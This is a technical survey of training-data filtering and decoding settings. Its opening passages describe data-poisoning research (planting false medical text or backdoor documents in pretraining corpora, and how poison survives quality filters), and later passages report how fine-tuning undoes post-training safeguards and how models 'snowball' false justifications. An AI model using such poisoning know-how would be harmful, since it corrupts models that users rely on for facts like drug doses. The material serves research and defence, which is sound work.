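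These attacks don't show that 250 documents could make a model repeat a falsehood about a well-known subject. The training data would contain much other text about that subject, so the proportion of false text should matter again. Medical misinformation is closer to this case. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical text in The Pile, a widely used public training corpus. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

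That dose, 0.001% of a 260-billion-token corpus, is 2.6 million tokens, which is still about six times the smallest dose in the backdoor study (420,000 tokens). Some medical topics are far more exposed to poisoning than others. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts how often each medical concept appears in The Pile. Terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, and names of specific drugs are among the rarest. The training data would contain few accurate pages to offset a false claim about an obscure drug.

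An attacker's planted text must survive web crawling, text extraction and quality filtering before it enters a training set. Researchers who insert poison directly into the training set skip this process. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HalfLife, a method for tracking injected text through these stages. A quality filter may easily catch random tokens but miss a fluent paragraph recommending the wrong dose, because the paragraph looks like any other medical text.

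### How a filter chooses what to remove

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes documents that contain certain words or come from certain sites. The original version of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, excluded every page with a word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". Blocklists take little compute, but they ignore meaning, so they can delete a clinic's page on sexual health and keep a threat that contains none of the listed words.

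Word lists also do little when developers apply them during generation. Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on the same list to zero in GPT-2, and the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations of a non-toxic opening fell only from 48% to 43%.

A classifier is a model that gives each document a score for how harmful it appears. Developers choose a threshold and remove every document that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more of the harmful documents but also more of the harmless ones.

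Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the 1,000 malicious pages in the imagined corpus and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Filtering then removes 950 malicious pages and 9,990 harmless ones, so 91% of the removed pages are harmless. The malicious share of the corpus falls from 0.1% to 0.005%. But the chance that filtering removes all four malicious pages about the printer is only $0.95^4$, or 81%. If one remains alongside the six sound pages, 14% of the pages on that topic are still malicious.

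Even the 81% depends on the classifier's errors being independent. Pages that promote the same scam tend to resemble each other, so a classifier that misses one will probably miss the rest. Removing duplicates helps because it reduces four copies of a page to one.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes most filtering of training data as simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from particular addresses or with explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says its developer removed duplicates, sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content, and personal data, and left detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

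### What slips through, and what goes by mistake

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared the decisions of pretraining filters with those of human annotators. The annotators marked 35 sentences as invitations to substance abuse, including an advertisement for cannabis gummies that none of the filters flagged. Llama-Guard and MD-Judge, two classifiers designed to screen chatbot conversations, both rated the advertisement unsafe. Using stricter classifiers like these on training data could also remove useful text. The annotators wanted to keep 76 sentences as practical how-to information, and one objected to a removal because people with a medical condition would lose health information.

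These mistakes affect some groups more than others. Gehman and colleagues cite earlier findings that toxicity detectors give inflated scores to text in African American English and to statements such as "I'm a gay man". A filter based on those scores would remove more of what these groups write, and a model trained on the rest may handle their language less well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that web text comes in many languages and that whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context.

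False statements are harder to filter than insults because toxicity scores don't measure truth. GPT-2's corpus and its replica share documents from news sites that have been rated for reliability, and at least 12% of those documents came from sites rated low or mixed. Removing these sites entirely would filter out some falsehoods, but it would also discard their accurate articles and miss errors on reliable sites.

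*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) questions whether large models need much filtering. Its experiments suggest that sufficiently large models tolerate low-quality data and can even extract useful information from it. The paper regards "non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality data" as potentially damaging, but found no large amounts of it in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training corpora. These results are good evidence about a model's general performance but weaker evidence about safety, because ten misleading pages would be a tiny share of an archive this size and could still be most of what it contains on a rare topic.

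### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large public experiment on filtering, described in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one feature of the training data at a time. To test toxicity filtering, they removed C4 documents that scored above a threshold on the Perspective API. They then fine-tuned each model on question-answering tasks and compared it with a model trained on the unfiltered data.

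| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in question answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

Models trained on more heavily filtered data generated less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it, which matters if a developer wants to use the model for moderation. The reverse filter in the last row, which removed the least toxic documents, gave the best recognition results.

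Longpre and colleagues note that the loss in question answering could come from having less data. Their tests of quality filters suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because removing more than half of C4 for low quality still improved question answering by 0.7% on average.

Quality filtering also made the models' output more toxic. One likely reason is that the quality classifier preferred text resembling books, and books contained more profanity and sexual content than any other source the researchers examined. Filtering for quality alone may therefore increase toxicity.

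Filtering at a toxicity threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of C4, but the same service at the same threshold had flagged only 2.1% and 4.3% of the two corpora in the 2020 study. The share of text flagged as toxic evidently depends a good deal on the corpus and the scoring procedure, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

Developers can also filter late, by continuing to train a finished model on selected text. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on the non-toxic part of a set of about 150,000 documents. When the model continued a non-toxic opening 25 times, the chance of at least one toxic text fell from 48% to 23%. This reduction was much larger than the word list had achieved, but the later training did not erase what the model had already learned from toxic documents.

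### Removing dangerous knowledge

The evidence for filtering is stronger for instructions and technical facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They were concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer cannot stop someone from fine-tuning such a model until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

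Their filter has two stages. First, a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents, flags any document with two or more listed terms. About 92% of documents pass. A classifier then selects which of the flagged documents to remove, so that a document isn't lost merely because it contains terms such as "pathogen". The researchers estimate that the classifier took 0.83% of the computing used in training. They also tested the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

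O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to threats but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this set, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and they compared the probabilities it gave to each answer on its own. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version and showed no visible loss in unrelated knowledge.

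The filtered models also resisted retraining. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, they still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it but did not weaken the effect of filtering. A determined attacker could train for more than 10,000 steps, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good training documents to be the greater obstacle.

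A study at Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one filtered and one not. Filtering reduced accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing gives 25%, they describe this as a 33% reduction:

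$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 0.33$$

The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

The Anthropic researchers compared several ways of detecting harmful documents, from matching names to prompting a large model to judge them. They ranked most of them by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that were really harmful. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply written rules did best, at 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller fine-tuned model followed at 0.94. But when the researchers used the large model to double-check what the small one had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's accuracy on harmful questions. The researchers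 suspect that the test documents, which were synthetic, differed too much from real web pages. A high F1 score therefore doesn't guarantee that filtering will lower the trained model's accuracy on harmful questions.

Both experiments removed whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead, which could preserve the harmless parts of a partly harmful page.

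### When toxic data helps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, appear to contradict the case for filtering. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of clean text from C4 plus text from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

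As the share of 4chan text in the training data rose, the base models wrote more toxic text but also became easier to detoxify. Li and colleagues identified a direction in the models' internal activity associated with toxicity and pushed the activity away from it while the models wrote. With this steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose, then increased again at the highest shares.

They think a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity poorly, mixed up with unrelated features, so suppressing it damages other abilities. More examples would make the representation more distinct, and a developer could then suppress it with fewer side effects. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity identified toxic text more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan data ($p=0.0002$). They call their answer on filtering "definitive",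 which is too strong for experiments on one small model. They chose a 25% share only to be sure of passing the optimum, and don't recommend it.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) classify web pages as safe or unsafe and rewrite unsafe material so that the model can learn about it in a safer setting. For example, they use a prompt to generate a conversation in which a parent discusses the original ideas with a child of middle-school age and explains why some are sensitive. They also add synthetic examples of refusals to the training data. O'Brien and colleagues report that Maini's and Li's teams both found filtered models to be less robust to some attacks, even after safety training. In O'Brien's tests, filtered models from the Maini project did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

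O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what the filter is meant to prevent. A model can pick up tendencies, such as abuse or willingness to help with a harmful request, from many kinds of text, and they require no precise information. Knowledge such as a laboratory protocol may appear in only a few documents, so removing those documents can remove the ability. The researchers present this as speculation, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

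Whether to filter toxic text from the training data depends on how people will use the model. If they will use the base model directly, removing toxic text makes its output less toxic. If a developer will steer the model and control access to it, some toxic text may be worth keeping. Anyone who can turn the steering off, as users of an open-weight model can, gets the more toxic base model. These experiments give no reason to keep documents containing dangerous technical knowledge, except that removing them may also remove legitimate science.

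### Why filtering cannot supply absent facts

Filtering only removes documents, so it can't correct an answer unless good ones remain. In the printer example, removing the four malicious pages leaves six good ones, and the correct address becomes the likely answer. If all ten pages had been malicious, filtering would leave none, and the model would have to guess the address, as it guesses an unknown person's birthday.

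A filter can also add to the missing mass. A fact that appears in two documents becomes a singleton if the filter removes one of them, and disappears from the training data if it removes both. Specialist facts are at greatest risk, because few documents state them and the technical terms in those documents can trigger a blocklist.

A model trained on filtered data does not automatically decline to answer, and one that scores no better than chance on a topic will often answer wrongly. That serves the filter's purpose when the question is about weapons, but it creates a new hazard when a user asks about the safe dose of a rare drug.

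A search tool can supply facts a model is missing, including those a filter removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models, which had never trained on that material, answered well.

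## How temperature and truncation act on errors

A decoding setting adds no information, so its effect on errors depends mostly on whether the right answer already has the highest probability.

### Two four-token examples

Suppose the next token decides an answer and only four tokens have any probability. In the first example, the right answer has 0.70 and three wrong answers have 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. Plain sampling at $T=1$ is therefore wrong 30% of the time. At $T=0.5$, each probability is squared and divided by the sum of the squares, so the right answer gets

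$$\frac{0.70^2}{0.70^2+0.20^2+0.06^2+0.04^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.5352}\approx 0.916$$

and the error rate falls to about 8%. At $T=2$, square roots replace the squares, the right answer drops to 0.48, and the error rate rises to about 52%.

In the second example, the most likely answer is wrong and has probability 0.55. The right answer has 0.35, and two other wrong answers have 0.06 and 0.04. Lowering the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=0.5$ raises the error rate from 65% to about 72%, because it shifts probability towards the most likely answer. Greedy decoding always picks that answer, so its error rate is 100%.

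| Setting | Error rate, right answer leads | Error rate, wrong answer leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| $T=0.5$ | 8.4% | 71.5% |
| $T=1$ | 30.0% | 65.0% |
| $T=2$ | 51.6% | 66.7% |
| $T=1$, top-k with $k=2$ | 22.2% | 61.1% |
| $T=1$, top-p at 0.95 | 27.1% | 63.5% |
| $T=1$, min-p with $b=0.1$ | 22.2% | 63.5% |

Heating doesn't rescue the second example either. It takes probability from the wrong leader but gives much of it to the other two wrong answers. The general rule comes from differentiating the softmax formula:

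$$\frac{d \ln P_T(v)}{d(1/T)} = z_v-\sum_u P_T(u)\,z_u$$

A small drop in temperature raises a token's probability if its logit $z_v$ is above the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities, and lowers it otherwise. In the second example, the right answer's logit is just below that average at $T=1$, so raising the temperature a little helps slightly. The error rate reaches its minimum of 64.9% near $T=1.1$, then rises towards 75%, the rate for picking at random among four options.

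### What each truncation rule cuts

If the right answer survives truncation, the error rate can only fall or stay the same. If it doesn't, every answer is wrong.

Top-k with $k=2$ keeps the top two tokens in both examples. Top-p at 0.95 keeps three, because the probabilities of the top two total only 0.90. Min-p with $b=0.1$ sets its cutoff at a tenth of the most likely token's probability. The cutoff is 0.07 in the first example and 0.055 in the second, so min-p removes the token at 0.06 only in the first.

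These mild settings lower the error rate in both cases, and in the second they lower it more than any temperature does. Stricter settings act like greedy decoding. Top-p at 0.5 keeps only the most likely token in each case, so the error rate is 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

When temperature and truncation are combined, the order matters for some rules. In the first example, applying min-p and then heating to $T=2$ gives an error rate of 35%, because two of the wrong answers have already gone. Heating first and then applying min-p gives 52%, because all four tokens now pass the cutoff. For min-p the effect of heating first has a simple form. A token survives if

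$$\left(\frac{P(v)}{P_{\max}}\right)^{1/T}\ge b, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{P(v)}{P_{\max}}\ge b^{T}$$

where the probabilities are those at $T=1$. A setting of $b=0.1$ therefore acts like 0.01 at $T=2$ and 0.001 at $T=3$. Top-k gives the same result in either order, since temperature never changes the ranking.

### Why high temperatures do more damage in a real vocabulary

The four-token example understates how much raising the temperature increases errors. Suppose instead that the right token has a probability of 0.95 and 50,000 wrong tokens share the other 0.05 equally, at one in a million each. The error rate is 5% at $T=1$, 34% at $T=1.2$, 84% at $T=1.5$ and 98% at $T=2$. Each wrong token is still very unlikely at $T=2$, but there are 50,000 of them. Lowering the temperature reduces errors just as quickly, to below 0.2% at $T=0.8$.

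Top-p at 0.9 barely helps at $T=2$ in this example. The right token now has less than 2% of the probability, so top-p has to keep most of the wrong tokens to reach 90%. Min-p removes all the wrong tokens, because each is still only a thousandth as likely as the right one.

Real distributions fall off more gradually than the one in this example, and many tail tokens are harmless. Still, the example shows why a moderate change in temperature can ruin a mostly sound output.

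### Truncation as noise removal

Why would a well-trained model give any probability to 50,000 wrong tokens? Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, trace this to the training objective. Training penalises a model by $-\ln P(v)$ whenever token $v$ comes next, and the penalty approaches infinity as $P(v)$ approaches zero. A model that cannot tell exactly which tokens are impossible therefore does best by putting a little probability on everything. They write the model's distribution as a mixture:

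$$P_{\text{model}}(v)=\lambda\,P^{*}(v)+(1-\lambda)\,Q(v)$$

$P^*$ is the true distribution of text, $Q$ is a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Truncation is meant to keep the tokens that $P^*$ allows and drop those that only $Q$ allows.

The mixture limits the probability of a token that comes only from smoothing. If smoothing made up a fifth of the distribution and were spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, each would get $0.2/50{,}000$, or 0.000004. Any token with a probability well above that must occur in real text in that position. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a sampler should cut a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to the alternatives.

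Top-p breaks the first of these principles. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document's opening word "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 removes every other Donald. Hewitt and colleagues proposed $\eta$-sampling, which keeps tokens above the threshold

$$\eta=\min\!\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-h}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant such as 0.0009. When one token dominates, $h$ is near zero and the threshold is 0.0009. When 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the threshold falls to 0.00003, so all of them remain candidates.

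Human raters preferred long GPT-2 documents generated with $\eta$-sampling to those generated with top-p, by 53% to 40%. But when the researchers gave GPT-2 Large a prompt listing countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while $\eta$-sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. They suggest that top-p may be better for answering questions, so a sampler that is more faithful to real text can still be less accurate.

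Under the mixture, truncation is suited to removing noise from $Q$, which is probably the source of invented words like "umidauda". "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, at the 0.02 assumed earlier, is about 5,000 times too probable to be noise of this kind. People do write it, so it belongs to $P^*$, as do common myths and insults. A cutoff high enough to remove it also removes equally rare true continuations.

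Hewitt and colleagues call the mixture idealised. They say its most tenuous assumption is probably that models estimate spread-out distributions better than concentrated ones. They also warn that cutting the least likely tokens could stop a model from discussing names and topics that are already rare.

### The softmax bottleneck

The theorem by Finlayson and colleagues, which says that a threshold can exclude every token that never occurs in real text, needs no assumption about uniform noise. It supposes only that the model never underestimates a token too badly, so that for some $\delta$ every token satisfies $P_{\text{model}}(v)\ge e^{-\delta}P^*(v)$. Now take a token $i$ that is impossible in real text. The other tokens have a true total of one, so the model gives them at least $e^{-\delta}$, which leaves

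$$P_{\text{model}}(i)\le 1-e^{-\delta}$$

Any threshold at or above $1-e^{-\delta}$ removes token $i$. If the model always gives a token at least 99% of its true probability, a threshold of 0.01 is enough. If the model can give a token as little as half its true probability, the guarantee needs a threshold of 0.5, which is close to greedy decoding. A threshold of 0.0009 is enough only if the model underestimates no token's probability by more than 0.09%, and real models are unlikely to be that accurate. The theorem is therefore a better explanation of why truncation can work than of the settings people use.

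Finlayson and colleagues also identify a specific source of error. Before computing its logits, a model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, with roughly 700 to 1,200 entries in the GPT-2 models they tested. It then multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get about 50,000 logits. Because the list is much shorter than the set of logits, the model cannot produce every possible distribution, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. Raising one token's logit also raises the logits of tokens with similar rows in the matrix, even when those tokens don't fit the text.

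They illustrate this with a model that has three tokens and a summary of a single number. It gives the tokens probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Given the matrix and a limit on how far the model can underestimate a token, the true probabilities could be 0, 0.70 and 0.30, so the first token might be impossible. No permitted distribution gives zero to the second or third. The safe choice is therefore to reject the token at 0.33 and keep the one at 0.17. No probability threshold can do this, because any threshold that rejects the first token also rejects the third.

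A sampler based on this idea must solve an optimisation problem for many of its tokens. The full version took over a minute per problem, and an approximation reduced the average time to about 0.1 seconds per token. The gains with GPT-2 were small. Human raters preferred its text to that of ordinary $\eta$-sampling by 43% to 38% at one setting and 48% to 47% at another.

Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, measured how well truncation rules adapt to context. They built a tree of sentence openings from English Wikipedia, recorded which words followed each opening, and calculated how many of the model's top tokens a sampler must keep to cover them all. They found that this number varies drastically between openings. If it is 200 for one opening and 10 for another, top-k with $k=50$ drops three quarters of the tokens needed for the first and keeps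 five times as many as needed for the second.

Zhou and colleagues' measure excludes unsuitable tokens that rank above the cutoff, because truncation cannot remove them. They consider these tokens a lesser problem, since most unsuitable tokens are in the tail. That is reasonable for fluency, which the Wikipedia test measures. But on factual questions the most likely token can be wrong, as in the second four-token example, and their measure excludes that error.

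### The dispute over min-p

Min-p's advantage should be largest at high temperatures, and the results from Nguyen and colleagues fit this. They tested Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Sampler | $T=0.7$ | $T=1$ | $T=1.5$ | $T=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature only | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
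| Top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 |

At $T=1.5$, min-p has by far the best score. But top-p at $T=0.7$ has the highest score in the table, though its lead is within the stated error. Someone who only wants correct answers therefore has no reason to raise the temperature to 1.5 and then use min-p to offset the loss in accuracy.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p and rejected the claim that it improves quality or variety. The first version of the original human study, by Nguyen and colleagues, left out the scores for sampling without truncation, which were a third of the data collected. Nguyen and colleagues had also pooled their data across settings to conclude that min-p did consistently better than top-p. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the samplers setting by setting,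 min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons. After they corrected for running 12 tests, only one difference remained significant, for quality at $T=3$.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from four families on GSM8K, at 31 temperatures and with up to six truncation settings per sampler, using about 6,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. They compared the samplers' best scores, giving each sampler the same number of settings to choose from. Min-p's scores were largely indistinguishable from those of the other samplers. With a second prompt format, min-p scored higher on 2 of 12 models.

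Much of the disagreement is about what to hold fixed. Nguyen and colleagues compare samplers at the same temperature, because users often pick a temperature first, and in that comparison min-p clearly helps at high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each sampler at its best temperature, and min-p's advantage mostly disappears. They accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but point out that all samplers do worse there. Their comparison is more relevant to reducing errors, because a developer can lower the temperature. However, its benchmark tests cover only school mathematics, so min-p could still have an advantage in other tasks.

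### From one token to a whole answer

A small risk at each token adds up over a long text. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being bad, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one bad token in 500 is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{500}\approx 0.39$$

If each token has an independent 0.1% risk of error, the chance of at least one error is about 39% over 500 tokens and more than 99% over 5,000. If truncation cuts the risk per token to 0.01%, the chance over 500 tokens falls to about 5%.

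The 39% doesn't depend entirely on the questionable assumption that errors are independent. Let $q_t$ be the chance of a bad token at step $t$ when all earlier tokens are sound. The chance of at least one bad token is then exactly $1-\prod_t(1-q_t)$, whatever happens after the first error. If $q_t$ stays at 0.1%, this chance is still 39%.

The calculation is wrong if the 0.1% is an average over finished texts and errors come in clusters. That average is half a bad token per 500-token text. If bad tokens come in groups of five, only 10% of texts contain any, but those texts are much worse.

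The risk also varies between tokens. In "The treaty was signed in 1874", the digits can easily be wrong, while "in" is almost certain to be right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) uses this to dispute a well-known argument that long outputs are doomed because a 1% error rate per token leaves only a 37% chance of getting 100 tokens right. Its model has $k$ key tokens with a high error rate and $n-k$ others with a much lower one:

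$$P(\text{no error})=(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Concentrating the risk in this way does not make a text of a given length safer. Ten key tokens with a 5% risk each, and no risk elsewhere, give a 40% chance of error over 500 tokens, about the same as before. But if doubling the text to 1,000 tokens adds only two key tokens, the chance of error rises to just 46%, compared with 63% under the uniform model. The risk in long answers therefore depends heavily on how quickly key tokens accumulate, which probably varies by task. A list of dates has many key tokens, while a long explanation of one idea may have few.

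Models can also correct themselves in later text, so an intermediate error doesn't always make the final answer wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) derives a formula in which small internal errors have little effect on accuracy until a task reaches a certain complexity, after which accuracy falls rapidly. The paper tested its assumptions on several tasks, and they failed in at least one case, ordinary addition with one of the models.

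### When one error leads to more

Errors can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of this. If a step fails with probability $\bar q$ when everything before it is correct, and each earlier error adds $c$ to the risk at every later step, then

$$q_t\approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q=0.1\%$ and $c=0.005$, the risk at the 500th step is about 1.2%, twelve times the starting level. These values are invented, and the paper did not fit its model to data. The formula also assumes that an error's influence never fades, so it only illustrates how errors might compound.

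Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as whether 9,677 is prime. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime, then justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9,677. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly said no.

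ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 83%. In a separate session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false justifications as wrong, and GPT-4 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models wrote these false claims to stay consistent with a wrong first token, not because they lacked the knowledge, and called this snowballing. These recognition rates may overstate what the models knew, because every factor they were asked to check in the questions about primes was wrong, so a tendency to answer "no" would have scored well.

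Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 hardly changed the error rates, which went from 60% to 59% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 82% for GPT-4. This suggests that most of the wrong first tokens were top-choice errors with a very high probability, which neither a higher temperature nor truncation would remove. Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the error rates to 9% and 4%. These models are old, and current ones often reason before they answer, but the experiment shows how a single early token can lead to several false sentences.

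*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) gives more recent evidence of snowballing in Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. The models wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search judged whether each claim had support. To reduce the effect of topic difficulty, Chakrabarti looked at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. The ratio stayed above 1 and still rose with model size under greedy decoding and at $T=0.5$, so snowballing doesn't require a random draw.

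The title is misleading about overall accuracy. After a supported claim, the chance that the next claim was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying by the ratios shows that after an unsupported claim, the chance fell from about 80% to about 50%. The larger model was therefore more accurate in both cases, but an unsupported claim raised its chance of making another by more.

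Some of this clustering may occur because neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure person, and a model with no information about that person will get both wrong. To address this, Chakrabarti used a stronger model after each unsupported claim to identify tokens on which the two models' predictions differed unusually strongly, and the sampler made those tokens less likely. This prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have come next. The result is better evidence that the text between claims matters, though some of the benefit may come from information in the stronger model. No human checked the labels, and the study has a single author, so it needs replication.

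Because errors snowball, a bad draw does much more damage at some tokens than at others. One unlikely token in a name or date near the start can affect the rest of the answer, while a slightly odd adjective near the end affects almost nothing. Ordinary temperature and truncation settings apply the same rule to both.

### When the sampler is faulty

In the cases so far, the sampler has followed its rule correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded answers from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers. The other two affected how tokens were chosen on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

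The first of these began on 25 August, when a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Truncation could not have reliably removed these tokens, because Anthropic typically uses top-p at 0.99 or 0.999, which removes tokens with a low probability, and the misconfiguration had given these a high one.

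The history of the other fault began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Two parts of the program used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround, then in August 2025 rewrote the sampling code to fix the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a problem in the approximate method that the software used to find the top-k tokens quickly. The approximation should have affected only the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) it returned completely wrong results.

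In the first four-token example, removing the top token, which is right, leaves only wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 30% to 100%. In the second, the top token is wrong, and removing it cuts the error rate from 65% to 22%. If a model's top token is usually right, this fault does far more harm than good.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. This recovery is some evidence against the view that one bad token ruins everything after it. It also means that a model can score well on a benchmark despite a faulty sampler. The case shows that sampling faults happen in large commercial systems, but Anthropic did not publish how often these two produced false or harmful statements, so their effect on the error rate is unknown. The company has since switched to an exact top-k method.

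### Why temperature 0 can give different answers

At temperature 0, decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Commercial services often return different text, even without a bug.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up billions of products for each token, and the chips split this work. How they split it can depend on the hardware and on the batch size, which varies with how many people are using the service. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits at different times of day.

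The number formats that make models fast round more coarsely. Anthropic computes next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, bf16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so logits of 20.02 and 20.05 both become 20.

Small differences in token scores between runs do not affect greedy decoding when one token is far ahead, but they can change which token it picks when two are almost tied. The two runs then have different contexts and may diverge completely. Long answers contain more near-ties, so they are more likely to vary.

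Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, doesn't remove this variation, which arises before any draw. Reproducing outputs exactly requires the same model version and software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Such software is usually slower. Researchers who measure errors at temperature 0 on a commercial service should therefore repeat their runs, as they would at any other temperature.

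## Do decoding settings change the rate of false statements?

Published advice conflicts. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, blame high temperatures and top-p sampling for nonsensical or false output, and recommend low settings. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, list greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures among the causes of hallucination.

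Neither paper tested its claim, and their examples involve different errors. Pesaranghader and Li imagine asking a model for the capital of France. At low settings it answers "Paris", and at high settings it adds that some people consider Lyon a cultural capital. Lamba and colleagues describe a model writing a biography of a historical figure who was a lawyer. The model calls the person a doctor, the most probable occupation, and bases the rest of the biography on that mistake.

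The French example concerns tail errors, which come from sampling unlikely tokens, while the biography contains a top-choice error, where the model's most likely token is wrong. Lowering the temperature makes tail errors rarer and top-choice errors more frequent, so both warnings can be right. Finding out which matters more for a given model requires measuring how many of its errors are of each kind.

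### Questions about invented documents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested whether decoding settings change the rate of false statements when models answer questions about documents in their prompt. Roig's method, RIKER, fills a database with made-up facts and turns them into documents with fixed templates. Software then checks each answer against the database, so no language model writes the documents or marks the answers.

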